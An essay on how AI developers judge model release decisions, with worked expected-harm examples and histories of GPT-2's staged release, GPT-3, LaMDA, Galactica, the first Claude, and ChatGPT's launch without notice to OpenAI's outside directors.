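# How AI developers recognise a significant model before release and judge the risk of launching it

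## What a release decision involves

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether, when and in what form people outside the company may use a model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make this choice several times a year. Before release, they can test the model to some extent, but they cannot observe how many people will use it or what those people will do with it. They must also decide who has a say in the launch beforehand and who is only told about it.

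### Models, products and forms of release

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window. A product is a system that a company offers to users. According to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion both as a product, in a web application called DreamStudio, and as a model that people could download directly.

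The difference between a model and the product built on it matters for safety because some safeguards are part of the product. For example, a misuse classifier is a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers, and someone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without it. The difference also matters for forecasting because a convenient product can bring a model to far more people, as ChatGPT did in 2022.

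Release means making a model available outside the company, whether to selected users, to paying customers, to everyone or as downloadable weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The most useful way for a decision-maker to compare them is by what the developer can still do after release.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
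|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems, before or without public release | Change it, restrict it or switch it off |
| Limited release | Chosen outsiders, often under stronger checks on who they are and what they do | Withdraw access from a short, known list |
| Hosted product | Anyone who opens the app or website | Update filters, monitor use, close accounts, shut the service down |
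| API (a channel through which outside software sends requests to the model) | Developers who build the model into their own products | The same, though withdrawal may break customers' products |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a developer who publishes weights, as in the last row, loses all the controls in the rows above at once. Websites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. Users with bad intentions can also train the safeguards out of their copies.

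Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. Shutting down the service stops future use, but it does not undo fraud already committed or retrieve answers that users have saved. A developer also loses control of a closed model if somebody steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

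A sensible approach is to take the reversible steps first. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release in which the developer gives hosted access to a small group, widens it gradually, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. The developer gathers evidence at each stage while it can still stop the release. But a hosted service's filters limit what users can do, so the developer can learn little from their behaviour about what people could do with a copy stripped of safeguards. It has to test for that separately by trying to remove the safeguards itself.

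Internal deployment is the safest option in the table in one respect, because the company knows every user. But staff may use a newer model, with fewer restrictions and wider access to company systems, than any customer does. Outsiders also see very little of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally. The wording of the laws may be broader than that, though. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined over 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

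### Who decides, and who is only told

The product team builds the product and usually wants to launch it. Executives, and finally the chief executive, weigh cost, competitors and reputation when deciding whether to launch. Some developers also have a safety committee that reviews test results and safeguards. The board of directors is above the chief executive, whom it can appoint and dismiss. Its outside directors do not work at the company, so they may learn of a launch only if somebody tells them. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the company. Escalation means passing a decision, or just notice of it, up to a higher or outside body.

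A body's title is a poor guide to its power over a launch. If a committee must approve the launch, it can't go ahead without the committee's consent. A veto is a little weaker, because the launch goes ahead unless the committee objects. If the committee advises, executives have to listen but may overrule it. If it is only informed, it has no formal part in the decision, and the value of the notice depends heavily on timing. A board told a month ahead can ask questions and order a delay, while a board told on launch day can at most ask for a withdrawal, which is impossible for published weights.

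Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that a company be required to notify its board or the regulator if estimated risk passed a limit fixed in advance. The board or regulator might also receive a veto or the right to give permission, and the company might have to run another round of tests.

The American aviation regulator long ago set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own limits, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

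Apart from seeking permission, a company has reason to tell a regulator about its model because neither companies nor governments can estimate the risk well alone. The company knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while governments have intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society's defences, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe.

### Capability, uptake and harm

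When people call a model "significant" or "dangerous", they often combine three judgements into one: what the model can do, how widely people will use it, and how much harm could follow.

Developers judge a model's capability by testing it. Some tests are fixed sets of questions or tasks, while in red-teaming, people try to make the model cause harm or break its rules. The results depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out everything the model can do by using prompts, tools and further training. If they try too little, a capable model can look harmless. The developer then usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

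A model's strong performance on dangerous tasks is fairly easy to interpret, but poor performance is harder to interpret because the testers may have missed something. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted by Zhang). Developers still try to rule out particular dangers by using tests to show that a model falls below some level of ability. If they cannot show this, they may treat the model as if it were above that level. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices develop weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

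Training compute is a cruder measure, but it is available earlier. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to select models for closer scrutiny. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept compute only as a first filter. Compute is a rough guide to capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk.

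Uptake means how many people use a model or product, how often, and for what. It can change the risk when nothing about the model has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot causes one serious harm per million conversations and that each user has ten conversations a week:

expected harms per week = users × conversations per user × harms per conversation

If one in a million conversations causes harm, 100,000 users having a million conversations a week would lead to one harm a week. At the same rate, 100 million users having a billion conversations a week would lead to 1,000. To get back to one harm a week, the developer would have to make each conversation a thousand times safer.

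A short test might miss harms this rare. At the same invented rate, testers who hold 10,000 conversations resembling ordinary use have about a 1% chance of seeing even one serious harm. They would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. Red-teamers are more likely to find harms because they look for them deliberately, but their results don't measure how often harms occur in ordinary use.

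The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant as the number of users grows, which it may not. Early users tend to be enthusiasts, while a mass audience includes children, people in distress and people who accept the model's answers without question. Some harms also do not grow with the number of conversations. A biological attack could need just one determined and competent group, so who has access matters more for that risk than how many people do. The risk of giving a model to fifty vetted scientists may be tolerable even when releasing it to the public would be reckless.

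This is why the third judgement, about harm, does not follow from the other two. It also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, what they could already do without it, and how well society can defend itself. Researchers use the term marginal risk for how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Marginal risk is a fair test for a single launch, but it can mislead over a series of them, because each developer can truthfully say that it added only a little to what its rivals had released while the total risk keeps rising.

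### When escalation is worth its cost

Review by a higher body takes time, and a delayed launch costs money. Whether to ask for review is therefore a decision under uncertainty, and a simple rule captures most of it. Review is worth its cost when

probability of harm × size of the loss × share of the loss that review prevents > cost of review

In another invented case, a launch carries a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss, and review would halve that loss. Review is then worth 0.01 × $5 billion × 0.5, or $25 million, so the company should accept a delay that costs $20 million. If the chance of the loss were 0.5%, review would be worth $12.5 million, and the company should launch without it. With a $20 million delay, review is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above 0.8%.

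The third term, the share of the loss that review would prevent, is easy to overlook. If that share is only 30%, review is worth $15 million even at the higher probability, and no longer justifies the delay. So a committee that sees the model too late to change anything, or that executives routinely overrule, may not be worth waiting for. The remedy is to bring the committee in earlier or give it more power.

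Notifying the board costs far less than waiting for its approval. If notice takes $50,000 of staff time and averts only 1% of the loss, then at a 1% chance of harm it saves an expected $500,000, ten times its cost. The expected savings exceed the cost whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%. A company can therefore have good reason to inform its directors about a launch even when delaying it for their approval would be a mistake.

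The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion loss and the public the rest, review is worth $2.5 million to the company and $25 million to everyone, including the company. A company that considered only its own losses would skip the review. Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the potential losses from their systems, which is an argument for giving a publicly accountable body some say in the decision. Averages may also be the wrong basis for the decision when a release could kill many people or destroy the company.

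Estimating the probability of harm is the larger problem. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance of a disaster that has never happened. Past incidents are few, so estimates have to come from models and expert judgement, and experts may not have thought of the worst outcomes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung add that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if a high one would stop its launch. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps on the path to harm, so that no single assessor estimates the final risk. This makes the result harder to manipulate, but errors multiply. If five assessors each guess too low by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

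Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. They have a similar worry about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose dangers they understood, and a safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has identified.

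The calculation is still useful because it makes people identify which of the four numbers they disagree about, and sometimes every plausible estimate leads to the same answer. When the answers differ, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would let risk estimates inform the decision without settling it, and rely more on capability, which developers can measure with less uncertainty. Many leading developers have done roughly that by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities the company tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. Within a framework, a capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Because the threshold depends on what the model can do, a chatbot of ordinary ability could reach 100 million people without crossing it.

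## Models held back on judgement, 2019 to 2022

Before 2023, no leading AI developer had published a capability threshold for its models. Staff tried a new model and argued about what they had seen, and somebody senior decided what to do. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is probably the best-documented case, because the company explained its decisions at each stage and a researcher later interviewed the people involved.

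### GPT-2, released in four stages

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a user's text by repeatedly predicting the next word. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. In OpenAI's main example, the model turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story featuring an invented Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. But even on familiar topics, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes made factual errors such as describing fires burning under water.

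Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes how the worry grew inside the company. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that almost every release decision at OpenAI began with people across the organisation playing with the new system. During 2018 they started asking whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and saw how good the model had become. Cameron posted samples for colleagues, noting which ones had come out on the first try, and the colleagues became much more alarmed.

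OpenAI had other reasons for holding back the model besides fear of misuse. Cameron said it wanted to do something "symbolic", because progress was fast and researchers would need different publishing habits within five years. Competition was another reason. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post on a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that rivals would soon start talking about the same ability, and that OpenAI should frame the discussion first.

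OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but kept back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or fake social media posts. OpenAI said it could "imagine" these uses, but it had no evidence yet of anybody doing these things. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. No outside body had to approve the decision. In the announcement, OpenAI thanked Tasha McCauley, one of its outside directors, for comments on a draft, so at least one director apparently knew beforehand.

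At first this looked like a partial release that OpenAI might never complete. In May it said it would release the versions one at a time and study the effects after each stage.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Much weaker than the full model, but enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
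| August | 774 million | Research with partners; more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the previous version; no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The partners were four universities and institutes that received the unreleased model for study. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found its text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. When it released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about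 releasing language models.

By November 2019, OpenAI had credibility scores for three sizes of GPT-2. Readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small rise between the two largest made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the 0.19 rise was measured against a version OpenAI itself had released three months earlier, which had scored 0.65 higher than the one before. Marginal risk is misleading over a series of releases, even from a single company, because comparing each model only with the previous one leaves out the risk that earlier releases added.

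Other findings were less comforting. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and had it write propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that spotted about 95% of the full model's text, but that is too low for practical use. Suppose that one post in a hundred is synthetic and the detector errs 5% of the time in both directions. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

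OpenAI reported in November that it had "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no instances of either. It also said that it couldn't know about every threat, and that motivated people could build similar models without its help.

### Did the delay achieve anything?

Nine months without visible misuse is equally consistent with OpenAI's restraint having prevented harm and with there having been little harm to prevent. It is easier to tell whether the restraint kept the technology scarce, which it did for a while. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, built at Brown University, in *OpenGPT-2* and put its weights online while OpenAI was still withholding the original. OpenAI completed the last stage of its plan, the full release, on 5 November (Synced, 2019), when a substitute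 was already available.

Some developers did withhold their models. Connor Leahy, who trained another copy of GPT-2, asked publicly for arguments that might change his mind about publishing it, and in *Addendum* he thanked everyone who had engaged with him. By then he had found that his copy performed significantly worse than GPT-2. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) records that he chose not to publish it. The AI company Hugging Face, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also withheld large models.

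Shevlane calls the result a partial success. He estimates that without the policy, a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2 about four to seven months earlier. He doubts that the field could do much better, because researchers work in hundreds of separate organisations, universities have little power to stop a paper, and careers depend on publishing. OpenAI conceded that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test case.

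Staged release also depends on keeping the withheld version from leaking. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman notes that they leaked after 12 days. She writes that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

Many academics thought from the start that the affair was overblown. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported within a day that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract the media. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Mark Riedl called it a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which he said had done good work, had made it look even better by stopping others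 from replicating it, and could now talk about saving the world. The digital-rights group EFF objected that a few journalists had used the full model before the research was published, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed.

The standard scores gave the sceptics some support. One common measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting a text. GPT-2 scored 17.48 on a set of Wikipedia articles, against a previous record of 18.3, and one researcher asked sarcastically whether 0.8 points had made it dangerous. The quality of whole passages had struck OpenAI's staff, but no accepted test measured that. Shevlane points out that a laboratory that says its model is newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, so rivals will hear a claim for credit whatever the laboratory intended.

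I think the publicity charge was partly fair, because Cameron's own account includes the wish to frame the debate before Google did. But Cameron also described real alarm inside the company months before any announcement, which suggests that publicity wasn't the only motive.

The complaint about outside research holds up better. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from copying it. Shevlane's figures support her argument. Training a copy cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which a state propaganda office could afford far more easily than a doctoral student. OpenAI also chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed giving that choice to a neutral board, so that researchers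 who reported unflattering results needn't fear losing access.

The Next Web argued that there was "nothing definitively dangerous" about GPT-2 and blamed the headlines for suggesting otherwise. Nothing OpenAI had found by November contradicts this. The company's defenders replied that certainty was the wrong standard. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat that they weren't highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* added that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

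The better defence of withholding GPT-2 is that it gave OpenAI practice. If later models were going to be dangerous, developers needed to learn how to withhold one while mistakes would still do little harm. This argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, though it means outside researchers went without the full model so that OpenAI could practise.

### GPT-3 and the paid service

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, instead of releasing them in stages as it had with GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020, and in June began offering access through an API to people it admitted from a waiting list.

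OpenAI expected much the same kinds of misuse from GPT-3 as from GPT-2. It said it offered GPT-3 through a service instead of publishing the model partly because it could respond to abuse more easily that way. It also said that the service would earn money for research and that few customers could run so large a model themselves. OpenAI again made the decision itself, but it now had a $1 billion deal with Microsoft, which took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

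OpenAI's control over access to GPT-3 proved useful in 2021, when it found that some players of *AI Dungeon*, a text game that ran on the model, were generating sexual stories about children. It pressed the game's maker to act. If OpenAI had published the weights, it would probably never have known. It dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021. Shevlane observes that the API gave OpenAI more responsibility for the model's social effects than the other new release methods he studied. The API also gave the company a business and made outside researchers dependent on its permission.

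### LaMDA and Galactica

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. Its researchers warned that such a model could produce false, biased or harmful statements, and that people might mistake it for a person. In June 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him. That August, it began letting small groups of users try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

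Google's executives made this choice against the wishes of some of the people who had built the system. Two of them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In December 2022, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers posed a greater risk to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. This concern proved reasonable in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's own chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

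Meta learned about Galactica's wrong answers through a public release. On 15 November 2022 it put up a demonstration of the model, which was trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopaedia articles. The site warned that the model could make things up. Users soon got it to write nonsense in confident scientific prose, including an article on the history of bears in space, and scientists complained that it would flood their fields with plausible fakes. The team took the demonstration down after three days.

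Meta withdrew the version it could monitor but left the weights, which it couldn't recall, available to researchers. This made sense as a way to stop embarrassing screenshots, but if the danger was that people would mass-produce fake science, Meta withdrew the wrong version.

### The first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, finished training a chatbot in the summer of 2022. TIME reported in 2024 that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it far more powerful than anything he had seen. He decided against releasing it and continued internal safety tests. He worried about the consequences, particularly a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

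In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release by "roughly six months". TIME's figure of three months runs from the decision to a rival's launch, while Amodei's runs to Anthropic's own release. The two are reasonably consistent. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so TIME's figure puts the decision around the end of August, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, a little over six months after the decision.

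The race began despite the delay. TIME judged that the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told the magazine that he suspected delaying was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". It is also unclear how much the extra testing could have revealed. Amodei said at the Council that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it.

### Capability, embarrassment or commercial interest

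Stronger models were not released more cautiously, so capability did not drive these decisions. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 but offered the far stronger GPT-3 to selected customers within weeks of describing it. The form of release explains the difference, since a hosted service is safer than published weights. Capability mattered mainly because it startled staff at OpenAI and Anthropic into stopping to think. They did not have test results of the kind that Anthropic would cite when it held back Claude Mythos in 2026.

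Fear of embarrassment best explains why Meta withdrew Galactica, and it explains much of why Google held back LaMDA. It has some use as a guide to risk, since a model that embarrasses its maker by inventing facts may also mislead its users. But embarrassment depends on the maker's fame as much as on the harm, so the same false answer could keep a product off the market at Google and be accepted as an early flaw at a start-up.

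Commercial interest is harder to detect because it so often favoured the same decisions as caution. Keeping GPT-3's weights private limited misuse and also protected something OpenAI could sell, and outsiders cannot tell from the choice which reason mattered more. Cases where caution cost a company money are more informative. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the strongest of these, and it counts in favour of Amodei's sincerity. Still, the account of his motives comes largely from him, after the event, and he gave it at the Council when asked whether Anthropic's talk of its mission was just marketing. By then a reputation for caution had become valuable to the company, even if he could not have counted on that in 2022.

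## ChatGPT and the board that was not told, 2022

On 30 November 2022, while Anthropic was holding back its first chatbot, OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a model that its own staff considered out of date. It was free to anyone who signed up and had a million users within five days. Two of OpenAI's outside directors at the time have since said that nobody told the board before the release.

### What was new about ChatGPT

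ChatGPT was built on an existing model from GPT-3.5, a series of successors to GPT-3. OpenAI had finished training the model in early 2022, and developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 through the API since March. Few outsiders knew the name because OpenAI did not announce the series until ChatGPT appeared, as AIwire (2022) reported.

OpenAI then trained one of these models further for conversation, in steps described in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with examples from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and taught the model to imitate them. Next, it took replies from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, had the model write several alternatives to each, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward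 model, to predict which replies people would prefer. It then adjusted the chatbot to score higher with the reward model, and repeated the process several times.

ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and refuse some requests. Users no longer had to phrase a request as the opening of a text for the model to continue. Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, remembers that its test scores looked much the same as GPT-3.5's, and that the main difference was an interface that needed less skilful prompting. So ChatGPT changed the product much more than the model. OpenAI's language models had mostly reached people through other developers' software, and now anyone with a browser could talk to one directly.

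OpenAI knew about many of the faults. It warned in the launch post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and followed harmful instructions. It had added a filter for unsafe content, but expected it to miss some bad text and block some harmless text. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, said in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that the model "couldn't even do arithmetic."

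### How OpenAI decided to launch

OpenAI nearly dropped the project. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that early testers didn't take to the chatbot because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company switched to building expert chatbots for specific professions, but lacked the right data to train them. According to a Forbes article quoted in Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot that autumn and revived it in November, after the specialised ones had failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes.

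Later tests gave them only slight encouragement. The team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus told The Verge that roughly 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman gave a different account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, where he spoke of about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay to use it. These may have been separate groups. OpenAI could not have predicted from either group how many members of the public would use it, because it had chosen the testers itself. At most, the smaller test showed how many people kept coming back.

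The staff were also comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in about August 2022 but the public had not seen. Brockman told Stratechery that whenever the company has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. He called his failure to foresee that people would love GPT-3.5 his "prediction error". An earlier OpenAI chatbot, shown at a Microsoft conference that year, had attracted almost no attention. Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished, particularly because Meta had just withdrawn Galactica.

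Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote and that Altman also pushed for an early release. Schulman and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. With two weeks of November left, Schulman set the launch for the last day of the month. Most of the system was already built, but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses, so the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of those two weeks red-teaming.

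People at OpenAI and journalists have given other reasons for the timing of the launch. Brockman says that the company wanted to test its servers and software with real users before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The New York Times reported that some staff feared a competitor would release a chatbot first, while Forbes pointed to the sudden popularity of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. OpenAI was also raising money from investors, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. All of these reasons could be true. Brockman's is the most relevant to the board, because it makes ChatGPT a trial run for GPT-4, which he says OpenAI's leaders already knew would change the world.

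OpenAI called the launch a "low-key research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the company saw it as a preview of a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and as a way to fix flaws with the public's help. OpenAI ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Fedus said the team didn't want to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

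The "preview" label lowered expectations, but ChatGPT was a full public release. Anybody could try it, whereas OpenAI had made people join a waiting list for GPT-3 in 2020. Altman was unsure how important ChatGPT was. In launch-day posts that Willison reproduces, he called it "very much a research release" but also predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal".

The Atlantic, in a passage quoted in Willison (2023), reported that many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved in the launch, including people in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. Other safety staff did know, since OpenAI thanked Agarwal and the alignment researcher Jan Leike in the launch post. But if many employees missed the launch, it is easier to believe that nobody thought to tell the directors.

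### The bets and the first user counts

The Verge and The Atlantic give different accounts of what staff expected. The Verge reported that employees guessed the number of users in a poll on the messaging service Slack, and most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody suggested a million, which others called wildly optimistic. The Atlantic described a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. There may have been two contests, or the person who suggested a million may not have bet on it. Either way, most of the guesses were far too low, since a million is 20 times the top of the Slack range.

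Altman's recollection is closer to the actual outcome. Kahn reports that in January 2023 Altman told an audience in San Francisco he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". That would have meant 100,000 users in the first five days, the same as the highest bet. But Altman was speaking six weeks after the launch, and people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

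OpenAI's preparations matched the low guesses. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept, and users often saw a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity. Brockman told Stratechery that the login system became a major bottleneck and that the public service was running on fairly inefficient code, although OpenAI's researchers already had faster versions, which engineers then rushed to install. OpenAI would probably have installed them before the launch if it had expected so many users.

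The first million users is the most reliable of the early figures, because Brockman announced it himself and OpenAI could count its own accounts. But it counts everyone who tried ChatGPT, whether they used it once or all day. The commentator Alan Thompson estimates in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022) that GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million subscribed users, nearly 150 times as long as ChatGPT took to reach its first million.

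Figures for the end of January are less certain. The Verge puts ChatGPT at more than 30 million users two months after its debut, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gives 100 million, which it attributes only to "some estimates". The best known of these came from the bank UBS, which used web-traffic data. The two figures may count different things, or the estimate may have been too high. The popular claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing internet service in history is based on the larger figure. The discrepancy hardly matters for judging OpenAI's forecast, because even 30 million is 600 times the top of the Slack range.

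### How the directors heard

OpenAI's board controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit and had nine members in November 2022. Three were executives: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the investor Reid Hoffman; the former congressman Will Hurd; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Part of the board knew about ChatGPT before its release, since Altman had pushed for the launch and Brockman had followed the testing. The complaint is that Altman and Brockman did not tell the outside directors.

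Toner first described this publicly in May 2024. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told a podcast, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said this was one example of Altman withholding information from the board for years. Toner was defending her vote to dismiss him in November 2023, so she had a reason to choose damaging examples. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

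She repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, was suing the company, Altman and Brockman for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose. Reports of the deposition differ on how Toner learned of the release. Robertson, Lopatto and Field wrote in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, wrote that she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

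Both accounts could be true if, for example, the employee's question reached Toner at about the same time as the screenshots. If the employee asked before the launch, Toner, an outside director, may have had a little warning. But no executive informed her in either account, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also reports that the news did not come from the company's leaders. Toner said this hadn't surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

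Testifying the same day, Zilis said that she and the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that the launch was made without any communication with the board. She said this was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally. "Entire" must be an exaggeration if the board included Altman and Brockman.

The directors probably complained after the launch, once they had seen how big ChatGPT was. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) presents her complaint as a sign of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release, but directors could not have objected in advance to a launch that nobody had told them about. Zilis also called it "that whole massive thing", as Robertson and colleagues quote her, and ChatGPT was not yet massive on 30 November.

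OpenAI's lawyers had grounds to question Zilis's credibility. She still worked for Musk's Neuralink, she was the mother of four of his children, and his lawyers represented her. When she said she now recalled messages she had not remembered in her deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. But Zilis had sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal in 2023, so she was not simply his enemy. More importantly, she agreed on the main point with Toner, who had told the same story two years before the trial and for different reasons.

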